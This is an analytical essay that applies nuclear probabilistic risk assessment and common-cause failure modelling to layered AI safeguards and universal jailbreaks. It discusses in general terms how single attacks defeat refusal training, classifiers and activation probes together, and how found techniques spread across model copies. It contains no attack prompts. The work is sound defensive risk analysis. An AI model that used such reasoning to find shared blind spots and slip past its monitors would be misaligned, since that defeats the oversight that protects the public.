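# Whether jailbreaks and universal attacks can be modeled as common-cause failures in risk analysis

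## Risk analysis, layered safeguards and universal jailbreaks

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complex system will fail, and with what harm, by combining the probabilities that its parts fail. American nuclear regulators began to develop it for power plants in the 1970s, and aerospace engineers use it too. A persistent difficulty is that backup parts sometimes fail together from a single cause. Analysts call this a common-cause failure and correct for it numerically.

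Companies that deploy large AI models similarly put several safeguards around a model, so that a harmful request that gets past one still has to get past the others. Attackers, and the testers who imitate them, sometimes find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past all of the safeguards for most of the harmful requests in a field, on every copy of the model. It is not obvious that a correction for common-cause failures in pumps and valves also fits an attack that someone deliberately searched for.

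### What a probabilistic risk assessment calculates

*Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), organizes the method around three questions: what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Analysts begin with the outcome they want to avoid, which for a reactor is usually damage to the fuel in the core. They list the initiating events that could lead there, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and estimate how often each occurs. Then they work out which combinations of further failures would lead from the pipe break to core damage, and how probable each combination is. They add up those probabilities and multiply the sum by the frequency of the pipe break to get the frequency of core damage from that cause.

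A fault tree is a diagram that shows which combinations of failures can cause an unwanted event, called the top event. The analyst starts from the top event and works backward to its causes, stopping at basic events, which are not broken down any further. Logical gates connect the basic events to the top event. An OR gate passes a failure upward if any of its inputs fails, and an AND gate does so only if all of them fail. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives NASA's account of how to build a fault tree.

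In a small example with invented figures, an emergency cooling system draws water through one valve and moves it with either of two pumps, so it fails if the valve sticks shut or if both pumps fail. The valve sticks on 1 occasion in 10,000, and each pump fails on 1 occasion in 100. The system's fault tree has two "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event: the valve alone, and the two pumps together. The valve contributes 0.0001. The pumps contribute 0.01 × 0.01, which is also 0.0001, provided that their failures are independent. The sum, 0.0002, is the probability that the system fails when the plant needs it. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because the sum counts twice the cases in which the valve and both pumps all fail.) If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, core damage by this route occurs about once in five million years.

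Stamatelatos and colleagues caution that a tree like this contains only the faults its analyst judged realistic, so a failure nobody thought of adds nothing to the total. They also caution that a cut set of identical parts deserves suspicion because one manufacturing defect could make them all fail at once, and the pair of pumps is such a cut set.

### Redundancy and the product rule

The second pump provides redundancy, which means that more than one part does the same job. Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, distinguishes redundancy from independence and diversity. Pumps are independent when each has its own piping and compartment. They are diverse when they work differently, such as when one runs on an electric motor and another on steam. An analyst needs independence and diversity as well as redundancy to justify multiplying the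 pumps' failure probabilities.

The same multiplication makes layered AI safeguards attractive. Call each mechanism that can stop a harmful request or answer a layer, and call the probability that it fails to stop a harmful request its miss rate. Three layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%,

if their misses are independent. Independence here means that learning that a request got past the first layer gives no information about whether it will get past the second. Without that condition, the correct formula multiplies conditional probabilities: the first layer's miss rate, times the second's miss rate among requests that the first has already missed, times the third's among requests that both have missed.

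The difference can be large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the second layer misses half of what got past the first, and the third misses 80% of what got past both. Each layer on its own can still have a miss rate of 10%, but together they miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4%, forty times the 0.1% that the product rule gives. The three separate rates are consistent with any combined miss rate from 0% to 10%, and testing each layer on its own cannot narrow that range.

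Stamatelatos and colleagues work through a similar case with hardware. A container bringing samples back to Earth can have at most a one in ten million (10⁻⁷) chance of failing to hold them. One seal fails with probability 10⁻³, which is too high. Three seals all fail with probability 10⁻⁹ if their failures are independent, which meets the requirement. They then assume that one seal failure in ten comes from a cause that would fail all three (analysts call this fraction the beta factor). The probability of losing containment rises to 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the limit. Almost all of that comes from the shared cause, so a fourth identical seal would hardly reduce it.

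These calculations support the general policy of defense in depth. According to Drouin, the idea goes back to the trench warfare of the First World War, and nuclear safety adopted it in the 1950s. The NRC's *Defense in depth* defines it by "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense", so that nobody relies on a single layer, however robust. The benefit depends mostly on the layers being independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten hypothetical safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability that all ten fail is still 0.1, and nine of the techniques have added nothing. The paper covers techniques that developers use to make AI systems behave well in the first place, which is a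 wider subject than filtering harmful requests, but the arithmetic is the same.

Defense in depth is still useful when the layers are not fully independent, though. In the invented example above, three overlapping layers let through 4% where one lets through 10%. Drouin also gives a reason for layers that does not depend on multiplying probabilities, which is that knowledge of accidents is imperfect and a second line of defense may help against an event nobody foresaw. But without independence, an analyst can no longer justify a very low estimate of the overall failure probability, and that estimate is usually the aim when the potential harm is a mass-casualty weapon.

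### The layers around a deployed model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, a model that the company released in September 2026 and rated as its first to reach a "Critical" level of cyberattack capability. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also uses classifiers, which are separate programs that judge whether text is harmful, and classifiers that work from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Staff and automated systems look for abuse after the fact, and accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail the classifiers used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Each kind of layer uses slightly different input.

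| Layer | What it takes in | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation, inside the model itself | As the model answers |
| Input classifier | The user's prompt | Before the answer starts |
| Output classifier | The answer on its own | While the model writes |
| Exchange classifier | The answer together with the prompt | Before and while the model writes |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activity over prompt and answer | While the model writes |
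| Account-level monitoring | Activity across a user's conversations | Afterward, and on later requests |

Most of these layers depend on the same text. Refusal training, the input classifier, the exchange classifier and the probe all use the prompt, either directly or through the activations it produces. The output classifier does not see the prompt, but it evaluates an answer that the prompt has shaped. To borrow Drouin's pumps, the layers are like pumps of different designs that draw on one pipe, and the attacker controls what goes into it. Account-level monitoring is the main exception, since it can use evidence from outside the current conversation.

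Giving each layer less text to classify would not solve this. Cunningham and colleagues moved to an exchange classifier because some harmful answers were recognizable only alongside the prompts that produced them. The additional shared text improved the individual layer, but presumably also made its input more like the model's.

A system with two classifiers does not always have two redundant layers. In the lower-compute design that Cunningham and colleagues recommend, a lightweight first stage screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger second stage, which decides whether to block. A harmful exchange escapes if either stage misses it, so a fault tree would represent the two stages with an OR gate. Two independent stages that each miss 10% of harmful exchanges would together let through 19%, whereas two redundant layers would let through 1%. For an early version,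 the designers set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks so that it would seldom miss one. Even so, multiplying the two miss rates would greatly understate the system's miss rate.

### Jailbreaks, universal and transferable

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its safeguards exist to prevent, but usage varies on how many safeguards have to fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt designed to get around refusal training, and the company tested jailbreaks on the model without the classifiers that protect it in ordinary use. A successful jailbreak in those tests got past only one layer. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack a model with its classifiers switched on, where an attack had to get past every safeguard to succeed, so the two kinds of result belong at different places in a fault tree.

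The tests also measure miss rates only on a particular set of requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, so its refusal training missed 8.5% of them. The miss rate would presumably be lower for ordinary harmful requests and could be much higher for a new attack.

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Evaluators use different thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues define "universal" as consistent success on a majority of the target queries in a domain. Their headline test is much stricter, requiring one attack to obtain answers to all eight target queries in detail comparable to what a model without safeguards would give. They also count an intermediate category, "high-risk vulnerabilities", for attacks that obtain answers to more than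 five of the eight with at least half the score of an unprotected model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of several companies' models by the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains.

An attack that gets answers to six queries out of eight is universal by the majority definition, and it counts as a high-risk vulnerability if the answers are detailed enough. It falls just short of the FAR.AI threshold, which requires more than 75%, and it fails the eight-query test. Two evaluators can therefore observe the same results on the same system and report different numbers of universal jailbreaks. For a risk model, this means that a "universal" jailbreak is seldom certain to succeed. Once an attacker has one, the chance that a given request gets through might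 be a little over one half or close to one, and an analyst can't tell which from the word "universal" alone.

A transferable attack works against models or layers other than the one on which the attacker found it. Universality instead concerns the range of requests an attack can carry, so a technique could extract answers to every question about one subject from a single company's model and fail on all others. Some of the techniques Timm and colleagues tested were effective across many models and domains, while the effectiveness of others varied. They expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to do worse, since companies block widely circulated prompts, but the underlying mechanism carried over once the testers had rebuilt it in a new form.

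The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives partial evidence of how hard such attacks are to find. AISI's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, but two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. The testers were skilled and had time to spend, so the results are little evidence of what a casual user could do. Because every system tested had vulnerabilities, the results do suggest that it is more useful to measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak than to ask whether one exists.

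### Many layers and many copies

One attack can defeat redundancy in two separate ways. It can defeat several layers at once, when a single prompt gets past refusal training, the classifiers and the probe in the same conversation. This changes the AND gate in the fault tree, and so the probability that a given attempt succeeds. An attack can also succeed against many copies of a model, because a company serves the same model to millions of people and what works in one conversation is likely to work in the others. This can happen even if the model has only one safeguard, and it changes how many attempts succeed together.

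An attack might beat refusal training on every copy of a model but be blocked by the classifiers every time. It might also beat every layer for an ordinary account but fail for an account under the stricter rules that OpenAI applies to higher-risk users.

The effect of copies is easy to overlook because they can leave the average number of successes unchanged. Suppose 1,000 attackers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success (invented figures). If their chances are independent, one succeeds on average, and more than five rarely do. If they all rely on one technique that works either for everybody or for nobody, then 999 times out of 1,000 nobody succeeds, and the other time all 1,000 do. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal to a regulator worried about a single catastrophic day.

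One answer to both problems is that this is ordinary common-cause failure. Risk analysts have long dealt with identical parts that share a defect and different parts that share a water supply. They estimate what fraction of failures comes from shared causes, add a basic event to the tree, and accept that the system is less safe than the product rule implied. On this view, a universal jailbreak is a shared cause of failure for safeguards, like the one that affected the three seals. The layers still have some value, which the analyst has to measure.

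The opposing answer is that a universal jailbreak invalidates the reasoning behind redundancy. A bad batch of rubber is an accident, whereas attackers, as Timm and colleagues put it, "search for the weakest link in security". By their count, the publicly known techniques alone combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. An attacker who keeps trying until every layer misses has selected a case in which the layers fail together, so the miss rates that a company measured beforehand on a fixed set of requests no longer describe how the layers will perform. Timm and colleagues nevertheless recommend several layers, and compare them to a plane that can land safely after one engine fails. The comparison is fair as engineering advice, but it leaves out an attacker who searches for a way to stop both engines.

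The two answers have different implications for what more testing would achieve. If a universal jailbreak is an ordinary common-cause failure, enough data on which layers miss the same requests will determine the size of the correction. If the attacker's search invalidates the method, that data becomes outdated as soon as attackers change what they try, and a company could measure the correlation among its safeguards very precisely and still have no idea how often they will all fail at once.

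## Whether a universal jailbreak meets the definition of a common-cause failure

Whether a universal jailbreak is an ordinary common-cause failure depends on how analysts define the term. They mean something narrower than "several safeguards failed together", but they have not all used the same definition. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in *Nuclear Safety*, reported that no standard definition existed, even though such failures had occurred in virtually every complex system that relies on redundancy. The most useful definition here comes from *Guidelines on Modeling Common-Cause Failures in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1998), which Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall wrote for the NRC. Analysts usually cite it as NUREG/CR-5485, and a later NRC report on the agency's plant models uses its terms.

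### The four criteria

Mosleh and colleagues count a set of failures as one common-cause event if it meets four criteria:

1. Two or more components fail, or are in a degraded state.
2. They do so within a period that puts the success of the system's mission in doubt.
3. The failures result from a single shared cause and coupling mechanism.
4. Each failure occurs inside the component's boundary.

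The mission is the job the system must do in the accident under study, such as cooling a reactor for a day after a pipe break. If a defect breaks one pump in January and its twin in June, and a crew repairs the first within hours, the plant has a working pump throughout. The two failures do not meet the timing criterion, even though one defect caused both.

The analyst sets a component's boundary by deciding which parts belong to it. A pump's boundary might include its motor and bearings but leave out the switchboard that powers both pumps. If the switchboard burns out, both pumps stop, but neither has failed in the sense the criterion requires. The failed component is the switchboard, which needs its own basic event in the fault tree.

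### Dependencies that analysts model directly

The switchboard is what Mosleh and colleagues call an intrinsic dependency, in which one component's state affects another's because of how the system works. Cascades are also intrinsic, as when one pump stops and the other breaks under the full load. Extrinsic dependencies are not part of the system's intended function. For example, two pumps may stand in a room that floods, or the same badly trained crew may service both.

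Analysts model intrinsic dependencies explicitly, so the shared switchboard or the overload appears in the fault tree as an event with its own probability. They can do the same for an extrinsic dependency that they understand well enough, such as a flood. They use a common-cause parameter, such as the beta factor, only to represent the combined effect of the shared causes they have not modeled individually.

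The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) makes the same distinction. It defines common-cause failures broadly, as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes", but in practice limits the term to dependencies that the fault trees do not already represent. It also advises analysts to model specific mechanisms explicitly whenever possible and to track which ones they have covered, so that they don't omit a cause or count it twice.

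The manual gives an example from the Surry nuclear plant in the United States. The plant's auxiliary feedwater system had a diverse design, with two pumps driven by electric motors and one by a steam turbine. Analysts identified a way for steam to disable all three, known as steam binding, and gave it its own term in the fault tree. If they had also included past cases of steam binding in the data used to estimate a common-cause parameter, they would have counted the same risk twice. A shared failure can therefore leave the residual class once analysts understand it well enough to model it separately.

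### Root cause and coupling factor

The shared-cause criterion has two parts, a root cause and a coupling factor, which Mosleh and colleagues illustrate with a pair of relief valves. Relief valves are supposed to open when pressure gets too high, but both of these fail to open at the required pressure because a crew set them wrongly, following one faulty procedure. The root cause is the reason a valve failed, here the error in its setting, and correcting it should prevent the failure from happening again. The coupling factor is the reason both valves failed and not just one, here the use of the same procedure for both.

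Components can share coupling factors for decades without failing together, because a coupling factor leads to shared failures only when a cause is also present. The IAEA's list of possible coupling factors includes similar design and the same manufacturer, location, and testing and maintenance procedures. Analysts use such similarities to choose the components in a common-cause component group, a set of components that they think could well fail from the same cause. The NRC report calls this choice a key step in modeling common-cause failures.

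The valves are a better comparison for AI safeguards than the pumps. A valve with the wrong setting still works, but it opens at a higher pressure, and it may look fine in every inspection that doesn't test the relevant pressure range. Similarly, a classifier with a blind spot blocks most harmful requests but misses those of a certain kind.

### Applying the criteria to a jailbreak

An analyst first has to choose the components. One could treat all of a company's safeguards together as a single component with one miss rate, in which case there is nothing for it to share a failure with and the question disappears. But the product rule multiplies the miss rates of separate layers, so the layer is the natural choice for testing whether that multiplication is sound. (Copies of the model could be components too, which raises separate problems.)

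If each layer counts as a component, a jailbreak's universality does not affect whether it meets the criterion that two or more components fail. None of the four criteria concerns the range of requests an attack covers. If an attack defeats refusal training for every question about biological weapons but the classifiers block every answer, only one component has failed. An attack that succeeds against a system with all layers switched on involves several failures, whether it works for one request or for all of them.

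The timing criterion doesn't carry over from hardware quite as it stands, although it seems easy to meet because the layers that act during a conversation all act within moments of each other. Two pumps that seize on the same day are both unavailable because they stay seized, but a classifier that misses one prompt still blocks others. An attacker might find one prompt that gets past a filter and another that gets past a classifier, both asking for the same harmful instructions, and still get nothing, because each layer blocks the prompt that got past the other.

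Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate these situations. "Behavior-level co-vulnerability" means that an attacker can get the same harmful behavior past each defense separately, with prompts made for each. "Prompt-level co-failure" means that the defenses miss the same prompt. They note that either can be large while the other is small, and that the formula for the combined miss rate of two layers applies only to prompt-level co-failure. For AI layers, then, "within the same period" has to mean "on the same request". Separate weaknesses still matter, since an attacker may be able to combine them. McKenzie and colleagues, whom Alotaibi and Ahmed cite, defeated a whole chain of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence.

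The boundary criterion is usually met. A layer fails inside its boundary if it received the harmful text, was running normally, and judged the text harmless. It doesn't fail in this sense if the attack came by a route that the company had never connected to it, or if its server was down. A classifier is built to judge hostile text, so misjudging that text is a failure of the classifier itself. This makes a hostile prompt different from debris in the water that two pumps draw from, which can be treated as outside the pumps' boundary because they aren't built to handle it. The IAEA tells analysts to check that their fault trees explicitly include events of that kind, such as blocked strainers on redundant pumps.

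### The attack text or the weakness

The criterion of a single shared cause is the hardest to apply, because the cause of a jailbreak could be either the text of the attack or the weakness in the layers that the text exploits. In the relief valve example, rising pressure reveals the wrong setting, but it would be odd to call the pressure the root cause, since the valves exist to deal with it. By the same reasoning, a hostile prompt is a demand on the safeguards, and the cause is whatever prevents the layers from recognizing it. The rule that correcting a root cause prevents recurrence also supports this view, because a company that blocks the exact text of an attack can still be open to a rebuilt version, as in the tests by Timm and colleagues.

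If several layers share one weakness, a jailbreak that exploits it meets all four criteria. But a single prompt might also exploit unrelated weaknesses, one in the refusal training and another in a classifier. In that case there are two root causes, and the layers have only the prompt in common. Similarly, an earthquake can crack a pipe and topple a rack of batteries that share no defect. Analysts usually model an earthquake as an initiating event with its own frequency, and estimate separately how likely each component is to survive it. That treatment suits a prompt that exploits unrelated weaknesses better than a common-cause parameter does.

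The analyst also has to decide how broadly to describe the cause. When the NRC assesses how serious a lapse at a plant was, it considers the potential for common-cause failure at the level of the "performance deficiency", meaning what the operator did wrong, rather than only the part that broke. For example, if a technician overtightens a bolt on one pump because the people who service both pumps are poorly trained, the other pump is also at risk. Describing the cause as the overtightened bolt would miss that risk. Likewise, if the cause of a jailbreak is a particular string of words, blocking the string removes it. If the cause is that all of the layers learned to recognize harmful requests from similar examples, many other attacks could exploit it. But a description like "language models make mistakes" is too broad, because it applies to every joint failure and so can't explain why a particular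 one happened.

Nuclear analysts also want more detail about causes. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a way of estimating common-cause parameters that explicitly includes the causes of failures, with the aim of making risk models more accurate.

Even a jailbreak that meets all four criteria belongs to the residual class only while its cause is missing from the fault tree. Before anyone discovers it, the weakness is one of the unmodeled causes that a common-cause parameter is meant to cover. Once testers find it, the company can add an event for that family of attacks, with its own probability, and should then remove those attacks from the data used to estimate the parameter. The parameter therefore has to represent undiscovered attacks, but the only available data comes from known ones, many of which the company will already have patched.

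### What couples the layers

AI safeguards have at least three candidates for a coupling factor.

| What the layers share | Layers that share it | How it could expose them to one cause |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of the protected model | Refusal training, activation probe | An input that changes the model's internal activity affects both |
| A base model or training data | Classifiers that a company adapts from one model, or trains on one set of examples | Each classifier can inherit the same gap |
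| The text of the conversation | Nearly every layer except account-level monitoring | One prompt reaches all of them |

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the shared cause is the protected model. They studied seven safeguards around the same model, some of which share no training data and some of which involve no training at all. Safety behavior in such a model is concentrated in the first few words of its answer. They reason that an input that moves the model away from refusing at that point is also likely to mislead a probe of the model's activations, a filter that uses its word probabilities, and a defense that relies on the attack being fragile. However, their measurements couldn't establish that this is why the safeguards failed together. The failures could also have coincided because some harmful requests are easier than others to get past any defense, or because of the choice of test questions,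 the attacker's objective or the shared grader.

Shared text is a coupling factor, as a shared room is, because it exposes every layer to whatever the attacker writes. But it can't fully explain why layers fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. Some were language models acting as judges, and one was a fixed set of rules that matched patterns in the text. All of them worked from the text of the same actions. Pairs of judges missed the same dangerous actions much more often than independence would predict, while the rules and a judge did so about as often as independence would predict. This shows that layers can work from the same text and still have nearly unrelated misses. However, the test had no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, so it doesn't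 show that shared text is harmless when someone writes it to defeat both.

Products from different companies can also share this factor. According to the Indian Express article *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, one technique from researchers in Italy worked on 31 AI systems, and the leading companies build their guardrails with the same basic techniques.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company fine-tunes two copies of one language model, one as its input classifier and the other as its output classifier. Either would keep working if the other crashed, so the dependency between them isn't intrinsic. A blind spot that both inherited from the base model is a residual common-cause failure, like a defect in two valves from one factory. The IAEA's manual says that analysts can generally treat fully diverse components as immune to common-cause failure, but it warns about diverse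 components that contain identical parts. These classifiers look diverse because they do different jobs on different text, but the base model is an identical part in both.

Using different base models wouldn't rule out a shared blind spot, though, since Yang's judges came from more than one company and still tended to miss the same actions. If both classifiers ran on one copy of the model, an outage of that copy would be a known dependency with its own event in the tree, while the blind spot would still be a residual dependency.

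An activation probe like the one Cunningham and colleagues describe also has a partly known dependency, because it takes its input from the model it protects. An analyst can include that connection in the fault tree, but the tree won't show how the probe behaves when an attack has altered the activations. One probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested was good at separating ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it blocked none of the prompts their attack had optimized, because the attack moved their scores into the range for harmless text. The analyst still has to account for this part of the dependency with a measurement or a parameter.

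A probe could also share a model with refusal training and share training examples with a classifier, which would put it in two common-cause component groups at once. The conference paper *Common-Cause Component Group Modeling Issues in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes such overlap as an unresolved issue even for nuclear plants.

For a classifier combined with an account check, whether a universal jailbreak meets the definition depends on what evidence the account check uses. If the check relies on who the user is and how the account has behaved in the past, a prompt that fools the classifier does not affect it. An attacker would have to defeat it another way, such as by opening a new account. The two failures would then have separate causes and share only the attacker. By the guideline's criteria this is neither a residual common-cause failure nor a known dependency, although whether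 an attacker's plan can count as a cause is a larger question. If the account check instead counts how often the classifier has flagged a user, it also misses every prompt that the classifier misses. That is an intrinsic dependency, and the analyst should draw the classifier as an input to the account check.

In the two-stage design from Cunningham and colleagues, the stronger classifier examines only the exchanges that the lighter one flags. If the lighter classifier misses an attack, the stronger one never receives it and so has not failed inside its boundary. The analyst represents this known dependency with an OR gate, so adding a common-cause parameter for the missed handoff would count the dependency twice.

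In this arrangement, shared blind spots reduce the share of attacks that get through. For example, if two stages each had a hypothetical miss rate of 10%, they would let through 19% of attacks when their misses were independent, but only 10% when they missed exactly the same attacks. An analyst therefore can't assume that correlation always makes a set of safeguards worse.

Safeguards can also depend on each other through the prompt text. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a safeguard that alters a prompt, or puts a safety instruction in front of it, changes what the next safeguard receives. The layers' miss rates on the original prompt may then be a poor guide to how they perform in sequence. Testing the assembled system addresses this problem.

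### Fixing the cause and weakening the coupling

Mosleh and colleagues distinguish defenses against root causes, which make individual failures rarer, from defenses against coupling, which make one cause less likely to affect several components. A defense against coupling may leave each component as likely to fail as before.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the faulty procedure leads a crew to set both relief valves wrongly 1 time in 100. A better procedure might reduce that to 1 time in 1,000, which is a defense against the root cause. Alternatively, two crews could each set one valve, using separately written procedures that each still lead to an error 1 time in 100. If the errors are independent, both valves will be wrong only 1 time in 10,000, but at least one will be wrong about 2% of the time instead of 1%. The average number of faulty valves stays the same, so a manager who judged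 the change by that number would see no improvement.

Patching a jailbreak defends against a root cause, but only narrowly if the patch blocks just the known text. Retraining the layers to recognize the whole family of attacks is a broader defense. Neither makes the layers less alike, and retraining could make them more alike because they would all learn from the same new examples. To weaken the coupling, a company would have to build its classifiers from different base models, train them on separately collected data, or add layers that use a different method or different evidence.

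Yang's results illustrate the difference. Adding rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught none of the dangerous actions that had gotten past any combination of three judges. A much cruder list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, but it caught two or three of the actions that each combination of judges had let through. (These figures count an action as missed if the safeguard only referred it to a human.) The numbers are small, but they show why a company that reports only each layer's miss rate could invest in the wrong layer.

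A company that diversifies by replacing its best classifier with a weaker one from a different base model will probably miss more ordinary harmful requests on that layer, and it can't know beforehand whether the joint misses will fall enough to make up for it. Two different methods can also fail together against an attacker who knows both. Yang warns that an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, and could word the same text to mislead the judges.

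## One defect in every copy of a model

A company serves a popular model by running many copies at once, all with the same weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. The layers around the model may differ from one another, but the company normally puts the same layers around every copy. Although the copies share their defects and are more alike than any two pumps, they usually don't form an ideal common-cause component group because they aren't redundant. The arithmetic for redundant parts therefore gives the wrong answer for them.

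### Redundant pumps and exposed copies

The NRC's handbook for assessing events at nuclear plants uses the example of a system that needs at least one of its three redundant components to work, so a fault tree would join the component failures with an AND gate. Someone who wants harmful instructions needs only one copy of a model to give them, even if every other copy refuses, so the copies' failures belong under an OR gate. Adding a component therefore makes the system safer, but putting another copy into use creates another place where an attack could succeed.

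If each component's failure rate stays the same, a shared cause makes it more likely that all of them fail together but less likely that at least one fails. Suppose each of three pumps fails 1 time in 100 (an invented figure). If their failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million, and at least one fails about 3 times in 100. If they always fail together, both chances are 1 in 100.

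The effect is much larger with many copies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company runs 1,000 copies and each has a 0.1% chance of giving a seriously harmful answer on a given day. If the copies are independent, the chance that none fails is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so at least one fails on about 63% of days. If they are perfectly coupled, all 1,000 fail together on 0.1% of days and none fails on the rest.

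| 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1% chance of failing | Independent | Perfectly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one fails | About 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of that number | About 1 | About 32 |

As with the 1,000 attackers, coupling changes the spread of the number of failures but not the average. For accidents, which case is worse depends on how the harm adds up. If a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, the coupled copies are much safer, because the daily chance of catastrophe is 0.1% instead of 63%. If hospitals or network defenders can cope with one incident a day but not with a thousand, the coupled copies are more dangerous. If every failure does the same modest harm, the average harm is equal, and the difference matters mainly to whoever has to cover the losses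 on a day when all the copies fail.

Coupling also makes a clean record less reassuring. If each day's outcomes are independent of other days', 1,000 independent copies would get through a week without a failure less than once in 1,000 weeks, so a clean week would be strong evidence that the estimated 0.1% daily chance of failure per copy was too high. Perfectly coupled copies would have a clean week 99.3% of the time, so the company would learn almost nothing from one.

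Real copies fall between these extremes. Because their weights are identical, a given prompt has the same probability of working on each copy. But a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that fails in one conversation can succeed in the next. If a technique works 60% of the time on every copy, an attacker who tries it five times has a 99% chance of at least one success.

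### When someone searches for the defect

Attackers can carry a failure from one copy to another, which nobody does in the accident example. Suppose 1,000 people each try a different technique, each with a 0.1% chance of working, on copies that all respond in the same way. Because the techniques differ, the chance that at least one person succeeds is again about 63%. That person can then publish the technique, and it will work for the other 999 as well. If that always happens, the expected number of people with a working attack is about 632, compared with one in both accident cases.

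Searching therefore makes a first failure likely and spreads it to everyone. This effect depends mainly on how many different techniques people try and how easily a successful one spreads to others. The number of copies hardly matters, since running more copies of the same model adds no new defects.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about one of the company's Claude models, includes a draft scheme with four criteria for scoring the severity of jailbreaks. Two are how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do and how many different tasks it works for. The other two are "discoverability", meaning how easily someone can obtain the technique, and "ease of weaponization", which is lower if the technique takes skilled prompting and many retries. A defect that only one skilled tester can exploit scores low on these last two criteria, even if every copy of the model has it.

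### Reactor units on one site

Nuclear analysts have a similar problem at sites with two nearly identical reactors. Damage to either core is an accident, so neither reactor is a spare for the other. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes how the NRC estimated the risk at such a site. Adding the two reactors' separate risks overstates the total, because accidents that damage both cores are counted twice. The sum also leaves out how often both cores are damaged at once, which may be harder to manage.

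For each relevant shared cause, the NRC team assigned a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a failure at one reactor implies the same failure at the other. Suppose a storm cuts off outside power to both reactors, and each then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage (invented figures). If the reactors are independent, the chance that both cores are damaged is 1 in 100 million. With a value of 0.2, which the team used for most common-cause failures, it rises to about 1 in 50,000. With a value of 1, which the team used for some very large groups of components, it rises to 1 in 10,000, while the chance of damage to at least one core falls from about 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, as it did with the copies. The team chose cautious values because there were few recorded failures to estimate them from.

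NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, a 2025 report prepared with Idaho National Laboratory, examines those records. It reviews 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 and identifies ten that affected similar components at two reactors on one site. In three of the ten, every component in the group failed. Six of the ten involved strainers, which keep debris out of the water a plant draws in. The report concludes that the link between reactors is usually weaker than the link between redundant parts in one system, except possibly in events such as ice or marine life in the water supply.

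The NRC advises analysts, until they have better estimates, to multiply the usual common-cause parameters by 0.1 when a group of components spans two reactors. For four diesel generators, this lowers the probability that one cause disables all of them from 46 to 4.6 in a million. For some components, including battery chargers, the agency recommends a multiplier of at least 0.2.

The count of ten is probably too low. Plants report failures separately for each reactor, so the researchers had to compare dates to infer which events were shared between reactors. They could have missed a cause that disabled two parts at one reactor and only one at its neighbor. The 341 events also presumably include some at sites with a single reactor, where no event could affect a second one.

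Even a corrected multiplier would be a poor guide to copies of a model. Two reactors of the same design have pumps of different ages that crews service on different days, whereas copies of a model have exactly the same weights, and weights don't wear out. A weakness in the weights is more like ice in a shared water supply, so a value near 1 is a more sensible starting point. Copies do differ in some ways, such as the instructions a business customer adds, and these differences might stop an attack in some places.

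### Copies that vote or check each other

The NRC report also has a rule that helps decide when copies are redundant. Generators at two reactors belong in one common-cause group only if operators can connect them across the site. At one plant in the report, the generators can't power the neighboring reactor, so analysts should not group them across reactors. At another, each of the four generators can power either reactor, so all four belong in one group.

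A copy that refuses a request in one conversation can't stop another copy from answering it in a different conversation, so the copies don't back each other up as connected generators do. A company can make instances of a model redundant in the engineering sense by having several judge the same request, or by having one review another's answer before the user sees it. The correction for common-cause failures then applies in its usual form.

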